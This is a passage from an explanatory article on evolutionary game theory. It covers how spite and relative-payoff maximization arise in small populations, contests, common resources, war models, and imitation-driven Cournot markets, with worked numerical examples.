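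The same pattern appears in contests where players spend effort to win a prize. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, find that the stable effort is n/(n − 1) times the Nash effort. If the prize is worth 100 and a player's chance of winning is proportional to its effort, two players each spend 25 in a Nash equilibrium but 50 under Schaffer's condition. With ten players, the figures are 9 and 10. The ratio stays the same when each player takes part only with some fixed probability. If players choose whether to pay an entry fee, they enter at least as often in the evolutionary equilibrium as in the Nash equilibrium, and together they can spend more than the prize is worth.

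### Hamilton's rule for harmful acts

Biologists had already come across the link between spite and small populations. In 1970 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal would ever be "ready to harm itself in order to harm another more", a question that Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, take as the informal definition of spite. Hamilton's answer used the rule he had developed for altruism. A gene for a social act spreads if

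−C + R × B > 0,

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the effect on the recipient and R is their genetic relatedness. An act of altruism can spread when the recipient is a close enough relative. For a harmful act B is negative, so if the act also costs the actor something, it can spread only if R is negative.

Relatedness can be negative because it compares the recipient with an average. It measures how much more likely the recipient is than a typical member of the population to carry the actor's version of a gene. *Sperm Sociality* gives the example of a gene with two equally common versions. An unrelated person has the same version as the actor with probability 1/2, and a sister with probability 3/4. The sister has closed half of the gap between 1/2 and certainty, so her relatedness is 1/2. In symbols, if Q is the chance that the recipient shares the gene and A is the average chance across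 the population,

R = (Q − A)/(1 − A).

Hamilton included the actor in this average. The actor is certain to share its own genes, so in a population of N otherwise equally related individuals, A = 1/N + Q × (N − 1)/N. This is slightly higher than Q, and substituting it into the formula gives

R = −1/(N − 1).

A harmful act can therefore spread if the total harm to others is more than N − 1 times the actor's own loss. For profits, this is the same as Schaffer's condition. The firm that raises its output from 19.8 to 24.75 loses 24.5 in profit, and its three rivals together lose 294.0, which is 12 times as much, so the population must again have fewer than 13 members. Schaffer's λ of (n − 1)/(N − 1) is this small negative relatedness added up over the n − 1 rivals in the market.

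Patel and colleagues show that the term with the negative sign stands for a benefit that returns to the actor; no relatives are involved. Suppose ten animals live where there is room for only a fixed number of young. One of them acts in a way that loses it one surviving offspring and makes the other nine lose 20 in total. This frees 21 places, which the young of all ten animals fill in equal shares. The actor gets 2.1 of them, for a net gain of 1.1 offspring, and the other nine end up with 1.1 fewer in total. With 30 animals, the actor would get back only 0.7 of a place, for a net loss of 0.3.

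The prediction about when such an act spreads is the same whether one calls it selfish or spiteful. Patel and colleagues reanalyse a model of territory size that Knowlton and Parker developed around 1980. In this model the stable size is 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a measures how quickly a larger territory reduces the number of young an animal can produce. Doubling the population therefore halves the stable territory size. Hamilton doubted that such harm would often be seen in nature, because very small populations tend to die out.

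### When competition is local

When individuals compete locally, N is the size of the local group rather than of the whole species. Patel and colleagues draw on the biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West, who argued in 2004 that the actor benefits from harming others only if it competes with them for the same places. Male fig wasps, for example, fight for females inside a single fig. A species may have millions of members, but the fighting becomes much more intense as the number of males in a fig falls, as one would expect from the formula.

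Morgan and Steiglitz show that spite can spread even in an unlimited population if success depends partly on beating the individual one meets. They use the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight. In their simulations, the resource is worth 0.4 and a fight lowers the two Hawks' combined payoff by 0.6, so each Hawk loses 0.1 on average. After each encounter, the animal that did worse may switch to the other's type.

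If "worse" means doing worse on average against the whole population, about 667 of 1,000 animals end up as Hawks. Morgan and Steiglitz then give a weight α to the result of the particular encounter. With α = 0.1 there are 815 Hawks, and with α = 0.2 or more no Doves remain. Both animals then lose 0.1 in every contest, whereas two Doves would have gained 0.2 each.

The weight α works just like λ, since each animal in effect maximizes its own payoff minus α times its opponent's. An α of 0.1 produces the same proportion of Hawk play as Schaffer's condition in a population of only 11. The expected amount of spite therefore depends on whom an individual has to outdo, and population size matters because it limits the number of competitors. Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, because an animal's success usually depends on the wider population as well as on single encounters.

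### Soldier wasps and bacterial toxins

True spite is much harder to explain if one counts all effects on the actor's surviving offspring, as Patel and colleagues do. In their model, it can evolve only if the actor directs the harm at individuals less related to it than those who benefit from the reduced competition. Suppose the actor shares a gene with its victims with probability 0.2 and with bystanders with probability 0.5. Its relatedness to the victims, relative to the bystanders, is then (0.2 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.6. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and the victims' by 4 satisfies Hamilton's rule, since −1 + 0.6 × 4 = 1.4 > 0.

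Gardner, West and their colleagues have proposed two examples of spite. In some parasitic wasps, an egg laid in a caterpillar develops into many genetically identical embryos. Some of these become sterile soldiers that attack less closely related larvae in the same caterpillar, which leaves more food for the soldiers' siblings. Some bacteria release toxins called bacteriocins, which kill competing strains but not close relatives that are immune. Releasing the toxin can kill the cell that made it.

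Critics can reply that the soldier and the bacterium are both altruistic towards kin, since each gives something up to benefit its relatives and the deaths of competitors are only the means. The algebra fits this reading equally well. In the numerical example, the bystanders gain the 5 places that the actor and its victims lose. Measured against the victims, the actor's relatedness to the bystanders is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375, and −1 + 0.375 × 5 is also positive. The two versions of the rule always give the same answer about whether the behaviour spreads, so they cannot be used to decide whether it is spite or altruism. Watson and colleagues define evolutionary spite as harm to non-relatives that benefits the actor's relatives, which combines the two readings.

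The cost to the actor is also open to dispute. The Scientist's *Spite's roots* points out that sterile soldiers have no reproduction of their own to lose, although one could count their sterility as the cost. Watson and colleagues consider examples of evolutionary spite extremely rare, partly because it is hard to rule out that a harmful act will benefit the actor later. Neither example is good evidence for Schaffer's mechanism, which requires neither relatives nor the ability to recognize them. Fighting among fig wasps is closer to that mechanism.

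A more recent model challenges the view that true spite requires such recognition. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024), offspring tend to settle near their parents, and individuals damage their surroundings at a cost to themselves. The damage harms later generations indiscriminately. This behaviour can evolve in local groups of 50, which are not especially small. Patel and colleagues' model does not include damage that outlasts the actor, so their conclusion may not extend to delayed harm.

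### When larger benefits favour spite

Forber and Smead (2014), in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, find that spite can become more common in a finite population as cooperation becomes more rewarding. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, sets out their model, in which individuals meet in pairs and each is always either prosocial or spiteful. A prosocial individual gives its partner a payoff of b, while a spiteful one gives up an amount a of its own payoff to leave its partner with only the baseline payoff of 1.

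| Own behaviour | Partner is prosocial | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | b | 1 |
| Spiteful | b − a | 1 − a |

Being spiteful costs a whatever the partner does, so no one concerned only with their own payoff would choose it. But since individuals never meet themselves, a spiteful individual has one more prosocial individual among its possible partners than a prosocial individual has. Forber and Smead call the resulting advantage the spite effect. Comparing the average payoffs of the two types shows that selection favours spite when

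b − 1 > a × (N − 1).

This is Hamilton's rule again, with b − 1 as the harm and −1/(N − 1) as the relatedness. If a = 0.1, spite has the advantage once b exceeds 3.4 in a population of 25, or 10.9 in a population of 100. If b = 5 in a population of 20 prosocial and 5 spiteful individuals, the prosocial ones earn 4.17 on average and the spiteful ones 4.23. Raising b makes cooperation more valuable to everyone, but it also makes withholding it more harmful. In Forber and Smead's simulations, spite took over a larger proportion of populations as b increased, and the effect was strongest in small populations.

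Larger benefits also have a second effect, which does not depend on the fact that individuals never meet themselves. To isolate it, Forber and Smead changed the model so that both types met the same mix of partners. Prosocial individuals then always out-earn spiteful ones by exactly a, so selection never favours spite. But as b rises, this fixed advantage shrinks relative to what everyone earns. In a population of 100 with equal numbers of each type and a = 0.1, spiteful individuals do 6.7 per cent worse when b = 2, but only 0.7 per cent worse when b = 26. Selection is then nearly neutral, and drift, the chance variation in who reproduces, largely determines which type takes over, so the proportion of populations that end up spiteful approaches one half.

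Both effects depend on the cost of spite staying the same while the benefits of cooperation grow. If the cost were always a twentieth of b, selection would never favour spite in a population of 25, and selection against it would not weaken as b increased. How far the paradox applies outside the model therefore depends on whether the cost of withholding a benefit rises with the size of the benefit.

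Heydon asks what happens if the result of an encounter depends on the combination of behaviours. In one version, two spiteful individuals who meet also fight, at an additional cost c to each. Spite then has the advantage only when

b − 1 > a × (N − 1) + c × (number of spiteful individuals − 1).

With N = 100, a = 0.1, b = 26 and c = 1, this holds for up to 16 spiteful individuals. Spite can still invade a prosocial population, but selection disfavors it once it becomes more common.

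In the other version, two prosocial individuals who meet each receive an extra benefit d. The threshold for spite then rises by d for every additional prosocial individual. With d = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, selection favours spite only if at most 16 individuals are prosocial. A few spiteful individuals can no longer invade a prosocial population, and a few prosocial individuals cannot invade a spiteful one. Larger benefits of cooperation therefore favour spite when everyone receives them, but not when only cooperators can give them to each other.

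Heydon considers these changes only a partial solution because near-neutral drift remains. With c and d fixed, if b is large enough, the difference between the two types is still small relative to their payoffs, and spite can take over by chance in roughly half of all populations.

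## Which games make relative maximizers aggressive

A firm in the four-firm market can work out its profit from its own output and total output, without knowing how its rivals divide the rest. Economists call a game aggregative if each player's payoff depends only on its own action and on one summary of everyone's actions, called the aggregate. The aggregate may be total effort in a contest, total fishing on a lake or, in some joint projects, the lowest effort anyone makes. Alós-Ferrer and Ania show that the stability of competitive output in a Cournot market follows from this structure and one further condition, so similar results hold in games with no prices or buyers.

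### Players that ignore their own influence

The counterpart of price-taking in an aggregative game is the aggregate-taking strategy, the action that is best if the player treats the aggregate as fixed. Write π(s, x) for the payoff of a player that chooses s when the aggregate is x, and x* for the aggregate when everyone chooses s*. Then s* is an aggregate-taking strategy if

π(s*, x*) ≥ π(s, x*) for every other action s.

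A player that reasons this way is mistaken, because its own action is part of the aggregate. For example, a firm with a quarter of the market affects the price.

The further condition is that the gain from choosing a larger action instead of a smaller one must not rise as the aggregate rises, which makes own action and aggregate strategic substitutes. In the market, a firm that sells 5 more units at a given total output gains 5 times the margin. When demand slopes downwards, the margin shrinks as total output rises, so the condition holds. Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove that every aggregate-taking strategy is then a finite-population ESS, meaning that a lone deviant never earns more than those who keep to it. The result also holds when several players switch to the same alternative.

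To see why, suppose everyone starts at s* and some players switch to s. All players then face the same new aggregate and differ only in their own actions.

- If s is larger than s*, the switch raises the aggregate. Moving up from s* to s did not pay at the old aggregate, because s* was the best action there. The gain from moving up is no greater at the higher aggregate, so the deviants earn no more than the others.
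- If s is smaller than s*, the switch lowers the aggregate. At the old aggregate, s* paid at least as well as the smaller action. Its advantage is at least as great at the lower aggregate, so those who kept to s* again earn at least as much.

The number of deviants affects how far the aggregate moves but not its direction, and the proof uses only the direction.

If s* is strictly better than every other action at its own aggregate, it is also the only ESS. Walrasian output in the four-firm market does not meet this stricter condition, because every output earns zero profit at a price of 1. Walrasian output is still the only ESS, because any deviation changes the price and leaves the deviating firm with strictly less profit than its rivals.

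The result is weaker when own action and aggregate are strategic complements. Every ESS is then an aggregate-taking strategy, but the converse may not hold. A deviant that chooses a higher action raises the aggregate, which makes a higher action more worthwhile, so the deviant may earn more than the other players.

Possajennikov (2001), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Aggregate-Taking Behavior*, had already used first-order conditions to find that aggregate-taking is often stable. A small increase in a player's action changes its payoff directly and through the aggregate. A player that maximizes its own payoff counts both effects. But the effect through the aggregate is the same for two players that choose the same action, so it cancels from the difference between their payoffs. In the market, this leaves only the direct effect, the margin, so relative maximizers expand output until the margin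 is zero.

This version requires smooth payoffs but not strategic substitutes. One must also check that the point satisfying the first-order condition maximizes the lead, since the condition alone does not guarantee this.

Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2009) point out in *Robustness of perfectly competitive equilibria to memory in imitative learning* that aggregate-taking leaves the price above cost when firms sell differentiated products. In the earlier duopoly with b = 0.5, aggregate-taking leads to the same output and markup over cost as relative profit maximization.

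*Conjectural Variations in Aggregative Games* (Possajennikov, 2012) restates the result in terms of beliefs. A firm in the four-firm market that believes total output rises by k units for each unit it adds will expand until the margin equals k times its own output. Cournot firms have k = 1 because they expect their rivals to keep output fixed. Firms that expect all three rivals to match them have k = 4 and produce the collusive output. When the whole population plays together, only k = 0 can be stable, although a firm with this belief underestimates its own influence. In an infinite population that forms groups at random, only beliefs that correctly predict how total output responds can be stable.

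### Spending more than a prize is worth

Suppose four players compete for a prize worth 100, and each player's chance of winning is

own effort^r / sum of all four players' effort^r.

Each player's effort is subtracted from its payoff, win or lose. This is a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying for political favours. A player that makes twice a rival's effort is twice as likely as that rival to win when r = 1, and 2.3 times as likely when r = 1.2.

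| r | Players maximize | Effort of each | Total effort | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own payoff | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 1 | Relative payoff | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Own payoff | 22.5 | 90 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | Relative payoff | 30 | 120 | −5 |

At r = 1, a player that raises its effort from 18.75 to 25 while the others keep theirs unchanged lowers its own expected payoff by 0.48 and each rival's by 1.92. Because rivals lose more, relative maximizers keep increasing their effort until total effort equals the prize. At r = 1.2 they spend more than the prize is worth. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) call this overdissipation in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*.

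This cannot happen on average in a Nash equilibrium, because a player that expects a loss can spend nothing. A relative maximizer can also spend nothing, but it would then fall behind its rivals. If one player drops out at r = 1.2 while the others still spend 30 each, it gets zero instead of −5, but each rival's chance of winning rises to one third, which raises that rival's payoff from −5 to 3.33.

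When r is above 4/3, a player who drops out does better than the other three, who all make losses on average. The equilibrium in the table therefore exists only for r up to 4/3, or up to n/(n − 1) with n players. Within this limit, total effort at the ESS is r times the prize, however many players there are.

The theorem on aggregate-taking does not cover r = 1.2, because no aggregate-taking strategy exists in that case. With the aggregate fixed, each extra unit of effort would add more to the chance of winning than the one before, so no finite positive effort is best. Hehenkamp and colleagues therefore had to prove stability for this case directly.

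Relative maximizers spend more than ordinary players because winning is worth more to them. Winning gives a player 100, while a rival's win raises the rivals' average payoff by 33.33. The difference between winning and losing is therefore 133.33 for a relative maximizer, who makes the same effort as an ordinary player competing for a prize of 133.33.

*Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) relates the ESS to ordinary Nash behaviour in a "transfer contest", where the losers pay for the winner's prize. In such contests, even players concerned only with their own payoff would behave like the relative maximizers in the table. If each of the three losers must pay 33.33, a player that spends nothing loses 33.33 for certain, while one that spends 30, like the others, has an expected loss of 30. Gu and colleagues suggest that many political contests have this form, for example when a government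 taxes the losers to pay for a policy that benefits the winners.

If the losers do not pay for the prize, it is less clear why players would accept an average loss of 5. In *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, Sano (2009) argues that imitation, the usual explanation for the ESS, is implausible here because it can lead to behaviour that is not individually rational. Ireland similarly doubts that firms would copy a bankrupt rival.

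Entry fees make overdissipation possible even when r is below 1. If r = 0.75 and each of the four players must pay 10 to enter, Gu and colleagues' formulas imply that all four enter under either objective. Ordinary players spend a total of 96.25 on effort and fees, while relative maximizers spend 115.

Overspending in practice does not by itself show that players care about relative payoff. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) finds that it can also happen when players overestimate the effect of their own effort. Slight overconfidence makes players try harder, but extreme overconfidence makes them try less, and the threshold depends on the number of players.

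### Common resources and wars

A shared fishing ground works the same way as the market. Suppose four boats share a lake, the average catch per day is 100 minus the total number of days fished, and a day's fishing costs the value of one unit of fish. Each boat's net gain is then (99 − total days) × own days, the same formula as a firm's profit. The boats therefore fish for 19.8 days each if they maximize their own gains and 24.75 days each if they maximize relative gains, which leaves them with no net gain.

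Alós-Ferrer and Ania show that maximizing relative payoffs worsens the tragedy of the commons whenever an extra unit of effort brings in less than the one before. Ordinary users ignore the harm they do to others by depleting the resource, and relative maximizers also act as if they ignored the harm they do to themselves.

*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's condition to states that can either accept a given division of a prize or fight over it. The states meet in random pairs, and a war is a contest with r = 1 in which one side may be stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the two sides are equally strong. If each cares only about its own payoff, each expects to gain 25 from a war and will accept a share of 25 or more. At the ESS, a state demands at least 27.8 if there are ten states in the population, 33.3 if there are four and 50 if there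 are two.

With only two states, a state offered 40 refuses because its rival would get 60. Each then spends 50 on the war and has an expected payoff of zero, so the state has given up 40 to deprive its rival of 60. With more states, refusing also puts it behind the states outside the war, so it accepts less favourable offers.

When one side is twice as strong as the other, an equal split can lead to war. In a population of four, a stronger state that cares only about its own payoff accepts any share above 44.4, but at the ESS it demands 51.9. The weaker side's minimum rises from 11.1 to 18.5. Both sides still accept some divisions, but only ones that give the stronger side more. Konrad and Morath do not test the model against historical wars. The model applies to governments only if something like selection acts on their decisions, for example because they copy the policies of more successful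 governments.

When groups fight each other, comparisons within a group reduce its members' effort. *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) models a conflict in which a member's effort also benefits the rest of its group, who do not share the cost. Suppose two pairs fight, and each member of the winning pair receives 100. Individuals who care only about their own payoff spend 12.5 each. They would spend 25 if they compared themselves only with the enemy, but they spend 16.7 at the ESS, where they compare themselves with everyone.

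### When harming others means doing less

In all these examples, players harm others by doing more. Alós-Ferrer and Ania show that if a higher aggregate lowers everyone's payoff, a globally stable ESS is never smaller than the action played in a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone plays the Nash action and one player switches to the ESS action. That player does not gain, by the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Global stability implies that the player earns at least as much as each of the others, so the others cannot have gained either. If the ESS action were smaller, the switch would have lowered the aggregate and the others would have gained.

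If a higher aggregate instead raises everyone's payoff, the same reasoning implies that relative maximizers do less. This is why they sell less than ordinary firms when their goods are complements.

In Diamond's model of people looking for trading partners, one person's effort also helps the others. Suppose there are four people, and each receives

own effort × total effort − (own effort)³ / 3.

The four people would do best jointly if each made an effort of 8, for a payoff of 85.3 each. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes an effort of 5 and gets 58.3. If one person then cuts back to 4, their own payoff falls by 3.7 and everyone else's falls by 5. At the ESS, all four make an effort of 4 and get 42.7.

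The damage can be worse when people need to coordinate. Suppose a joint project's success depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, and each person receives twice that lowest effort minus their own effort. Any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because working harder than the others achieves nothing and working less holds the project back. If everyone makes an effort of 10, each gets 10. A person who cuts back to 9 gets 9, but the others get only 8. Cutting back puts a person ahead of the others in this way at every positive effort level, so the only ESS is the worst Nash equilibrium, in which everyone does nothing and receives nothing.

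### When relative comparison makes little difference

In a constant-sum game, players divide a fixed total, so a player can get ahead of the average only by increasing its own payoff. Ania (2005) proves in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* that the symmetric Nash equilibria and the ESS coincide in such games.

The investment model in *The Asset Market Game* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2003) has this property as long as every asset has at least one investor. Investors divide their money among assets in fixed supply, and each asset's price equals the total amount invested in it. In the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, everyone invests in proportion to expected returns, and this strategy is also an ESS. Suppose two assets have expected returns of 60 and 40, and each of four equally wealthy investors puts 60 per cent of their money in the first and the rest in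 the second. Each expects a return of 25. An investor who moves everything into the first asset drives up its price and expects only 21.4, while the others each expect 26.2.

Ania shows that the two concepts also coincide when any change of action affects the player's own payoff more than anyone else's. Suppose each of four players can pay 1 into a fund that returns 0.4 to every player. Paying costs the player a net 0.6 and gives each of the others 0.4, so nobody pays under either objective. Markets with smooth payoffs rarely meet this condition. For example, a small increase in a firm's output above the Cournot level harms its rivals far more than the firm itself. Hehenkamp, Possajennikov and Guse later identified other classes of games where the two concepts coincide, but Ania regards such games as exceptions.

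Price competition between firms selling identical goods is one of these exceptions. If unit costs are constant, ordinary firms already undercut one another until the price equals unit cost, so a relative objective changes nothing. If unit costs rise with output, many prices can be Nash equilibria. Ania gives an example with two firms in which buyers demand 10 − p units at price p, all buy from the cheaper firm, and producing q units costs q²/2. Any common price from 2 to about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium, but only 3.33 is an ESS.

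Relative comparison lowers high prices in this market and raises low ones. At a common price of 4, each firm earns 7.5. If one cuts its price to 3.9, it must serve the whole market at a higher unit cost and its profit falls to 5.2, but its rival earns nothing. At a common price of 2.5, each firm earns 2.3. A firm that raises its price loses all its customers and earns nothing, but its rival must serve the whole market and loses 9.4. Each firm earns 5.6 at a price of 3.33, which is also the competitive price.

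Ania explains that copying the more successful firm's price never lowers the imitator's own profit in this game. A firm that deviates from an ESS earns no more than the others, so returning to the common price counts as copying a successful rival. Since returning cannot lower the firm's profit, deviating could not have raised it, and the ESS must be a Nash equilibrium. In a Cournot market, by contrast, a firm that copies a larger and more profitable rival can reduce its own profit.

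### Who gains from the extra effort

The effects of relative maximization on people outside the game can differ greatly between games, even when the players' losses are the same. The table compares the outcome under relative maximization with the ordinary Nash equilibrium in the four-firm market, the fishery and the contest with r = 1, assuming that the boats sell their catch at a fixed price.

| Four players | Change in players' total payoff | Change for outsiders |
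|---|---|---|
| Market | −1,568 | +1,764 |
| Fishery | −1,568 | 0 |
| Contest for 100 | −25 | 0 |

In the market, lower prices transfer the firms' lost profit to the buyers, who also gain from the additional units they buy, so total surplus rises by 196. In the fishery, the boats spend more time fishing but deplete the stock, so the total catch falls from 1,647 to 99.

In the contest, the players spend another 25 on a prize whose value hasn't risen. Whether the extra spending is wasted depends on what it buys. If it buys lobbyists' time or weapons that have no other use, nobody gains what the players lose. If it goes to bribes, the official who takes them gains exactly what the players lose. If it funds research, other people may benefit from the losers' work as well as the winner's.

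## How copying the most profitable firm leads to competitive output

A firm that cannot work out its most profitable output may still be able to see which firm in its market earned the most last year and copy that firm's output. Vega-Redondo (1997) proved in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that when all the firms in a quantity-setting market do this, and very occasionally try a different output, they produce the competitive (Walrasian) output almost all the time. The firms copy the top earner to raise their own profits, not to harm or outdo one another.

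### The process step by step

The firms choose from a finite list of outputs that includes the Walrasian one. In the four-firm market, the list might contain all multiples of 0.025. Each period goes as follows:

1. Every firm sees what each firm produced in the last period and how much profit it made.
2. Each firm gets a chance to change its output with some fixed probability. Otherwise it produces the same amount as before, which economists call inertia.
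3. A firm that can change its output copies the firm with the highest profit. If several firms tie, it picks one of them at random.
4. With a small probability, it makes a mistake and picks any output from the list instead.

Schipper (2005), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, points out that these mistakes can also represent deliberate experiments, or the choices of new firms that replace old ones and know nothing about the market.

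Suppose the four firms start by producing 10, 15, 20 and 25 units. Total output is 70 and the margin is 29 per unit, so they earn 290, 435, 580 and 725. If every firm gets the chance to adjust, they all copy the most profitable firm and produce 25. Total output rises to 100, the price falls to zero, and each firm loses 25. The firms then stay at this output, because they all produce the same amount and none has a more profitable firm to copy.

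If one firm then mistakenly lowers its output to 24.75, the price rises to 0.25 and every firm loses 0.75 per unit. That firm loses 18.56, while the others lose 18.75 each because they sell slightly more. The others copy it, and all four end up at the Walrasian output with zero profit.

Copying the most profitable firm leads to competitive output because firms in the same market sell at the same price. When the price is above cost, the largest firm earns the most, and when it is below cost, the smallest firm loses the least. A firm that compares profits within one period therefore learns whether selling more at the current price is profitable, but not how its output affects that price. It ends up behaving like a price taker, even if it knows nothing about prices.

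The firms' profits can fall at every step without the firms noticing why. In the earlier table, firms producing the Walrasian output of 24.75 always earned more than those producing the Cournot output of 19.8, but a firm that switches to 24.75 earns less than it did before. When the last firm switches, for example, its profit falls from 98.0 to zero.

### Counting mistakes

Without mistakes, the process stops as soon as all four firms produce the same amount, whatever that amount is. Mistakes let the firms move from any combination of outputs to any other, so the share of time they spend at each combination in the long run does not depend on where they started. A combination is stochastically stable if this share does not approach zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

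To find the stable combinations, one counts how many mistakes it takes to get from one to another. Suppose all four firms produce q and one slips to m. Its lead over each rival is

lead = (99 − 3q − m) × (m − q).

The first bracket is the margin. (If the price falls to zero, the margin is −1 instead, but the lead has the same sign.) The rivals may copy the slip only if the lead is not negative, so m must lie between q and 99 − 3q.

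| Common output | Single slips that rivals may copy |
|---|---|
| 12.375 (collusive) | up to 61.875 |
| 19.8 (Cournot) | up to 39.6 |
| 24.75 (Walrasian) | none |
| 25 | down to 24 |
| 39.6 | down to 0 |

Whatever the common output is, the range includes the Walrasian output, 24.75, so a single slip can take the firms there. Once they are there, both ends of the range are 24.75, so no single slip can lead them to a different common output. By Schaffer's stability condition, a firm that slips alone earns less than its rivals, so it goes back to copying them.

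Firms leave the Walrasian output only if at least two of them make mistakes at the same time. If one firm mistakenly produces 10 and another 30, the margin is 9.5. The firm producing 30 earns 285, more than the 235 earned by those that stayed at 24.75, so the others may copy it. But if each firm makes a mistake one time in a thousand, two particular firms make mistakes together only one time in a million. As mistakes become rarer, departures from the Walrasian output become rare much faster than returns to it, and the share of time spent there approaches 100 per cent.

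The firms need not move directly to the competitive output. If they start at the Cournot output and one mistakenly produces 35, it earns 161 while its rivals earn 91. If the rivals all copy it, each firm makes a loss of 35, and they all keep producing 35 until one mistakenly chooses a lower output. The theorem therefore describes where the firms spend their time and does not imply that the price falls steadily.

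*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001) extends the proof to aggregative games with the kind of strategic substitutes described earlier, provided there is only one aggregate-taking strategy. Schipper also notes that convergence is fast for this method. A mistake by one player is enough to cause a change, whereas many similar models require several players to make the same mistake at once.

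### Slightly unequal costs

Vega-Redondo assumed that all firms have identical costs. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) shows that his result no longer holds if one firm has even a slightly lower fixed cost than the others.

Suppose one of the four firms has a fixed cost 1 lower than the others, about a quarter of one per cent of the Cournot profit, and firms choose outputs in steps of 0.01. All four produce 24.75, and then the low-cost firm slips to 24.74. It now earns 0.0001 less than each rival before fixed costs, but its lower fixed cost still leaves its profit almost 1 higher. Its rivals attribute the higher profit to its output and switch to 24.74.

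The same thing can happen at 24.74 and at every output below that. Each step down reduces the low-cost firm's profit relative to its rivals' by 0.01 times the margin. The margin never exceeds 99, so this loss is always less than 1, and a series of single slips can take the firms down to zero. Upward slips can likewise take them above the Walrasian output. Every output that all four firms might share is therefore stochastically stable.

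Apesteguia and colleagues prove that for any difference in fixed cost, however small, the firms spend a positive share of their time at each output if the steps between outputs are small enough. That share could be tiny, so they ran simulations to see whether the effect matters in practice. They simulated markets of three firms with no production costs and a price of 120 minus total output. Each firm could choose outputs from the collusive 20 to the Walrasian 40. One firm received a bonus of 50 per period, compared with a Cournot profit of 900.

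When firms made mistakes 10 or 20 per cent of the time, average profits over 60 periods, excluding the bonus, were 35 to 38 per cent higher than without it. A small cost advantage can therefore weaken competition among firms that follow the rule mechanically, though Apesteguia and colleagues found no such effect among people in laboratory experiments.

*Evolution of Conjectures in Cournot Oligopoly* (Thijssen, 2002) describes a 1999 extension of the model by Alós-Ferrer, Ania and Vega-Redondo in which firms can enter and leave the market. With decreasing returns to scale, the market still settles at the Walrasian outcome, but with increasing returns it ends up as a monopoly.

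### Remembering earlier profits

Firms in Vega-Redondo's process compare only profits from the same period. If they also remember the previous period, they can notice that they used to earn more. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2004 paper by Carlos Alós-Ferrer for the point that comparing profits over time can push firms away from the Walrasian output.

Suppose all four firms in the four-firm market have been producing 19.8 and earning 392.0, and one mistakenly raises its output to 24.75. It now earns 367.5 and the others earn 294.0. A firm that looks only at the last period copies the larger output. A firm that looks at the last two periods sees that the highest profit was the 392.0 everyone earned at 19.8, so it returns to 19.8.

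When firms remember past profits, a single firm's mistake does not spread if the common output is between the Cournot and Walrasian levels. A firm that produces more by mistake earns less than it did before, and a firm that produces less earns less than its rivals do now, so no one copies either mistake. At the collusive output, however, a firm that mistakenly raises its output from 12.375 to 19.8 increases its profit from 612.6 to 833.1. This is more than any firm remembers earning, so its rivals copy it.

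This protection also depends on the firm that made the mistake correcting it before its rivals forget the profit of 392.0. If inertia keeps the firm at 24.75 longer than that, its rivals see only that it earns 367.5 while they earn 294.0, and they copy it. How competitive the market becomes therefore depends on how long firms remember compared with how long they take to adjust.

### Copying firms in other markets

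A shop might copy the most successful shop in its own street, or a similar shop in another town. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005) shows that whom a shop copies can matter more than the exact rule it uses for copying.

Suppose there are many separate markets like the four-firm one, and each firm looks only at its counterparts in the other markets. All firms produce the Walrasian output and earn zero profit, until one cuts its output to 12.375. It then earns 153.1, and its three local rivals earn 306.3 each. Its counterparts in other markets still earn nothing, so they copy the cut, though it would look like a failure if firms compared themselves with their local rivals.

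At the Cournot output, a firm that changes its output lowers its own profit. Its counterparts, whose rivals produce the same amount, then earn more than it does and have no reason to follow. Nash equilibrium is defined by this same comparison between changing output and keeping it the same while rivals' output is fixed, so copying counterparts leads to the Cournot output instead of the Walrasian one.

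In Apesteguia and colleagues' model, nine firms form three markets of three at random each period. Each firm has one of three fixed roles, and each market contains one firm in each role. The price is again 120 minus total output, production costs nothing, and each firm can produce 20, 23, 30, 36 or 40 units. The Cournot output is 30 units per firm.

| Whom firms can see | Stochastically stable outputs | Average profit in simulations |
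|---|---|---|
| Rivals in their own market | 40 | 205 |
| Firms in the same role elsewhere | 30 | 855 |
| Both | 30 and 36, and in some cases 40 | 591 |

When firms see both groups, the same output may have earned different profits in different markets. If firms judge an output by its average profit, only outputs of 30 and 36 are stable. If they judge it by its highest profit, 40 is also stable.

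In the simulations, firms copied the most profitable output they could see 80 per cent of the time and chose at random otherwise. The figures are averages over the second half of 60 periods. Firms would have earned 900 at the Cournot equilibrium and nothing at the Walrasian one. The random choices kept profits noticeably above zero even in the most competitive markets, but profits still ranked in the order the theory predicts.

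The predictions hold for any rule under which firms sometimes copy the best output they see and never switch to an output that did worse than their own. The economist Karl Schlag proposed a rule of this kind, under which firms are more likely to copy when the difference in profit is large. He also proposed a rule under which firms sometimes copy an output that did worse. Apesteguia and colleagues find that under this second rule, every outcome in which all firms produce the same output is stochastically stable, regardless of which firms each firm observes.

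### Imitators against firms that calculate

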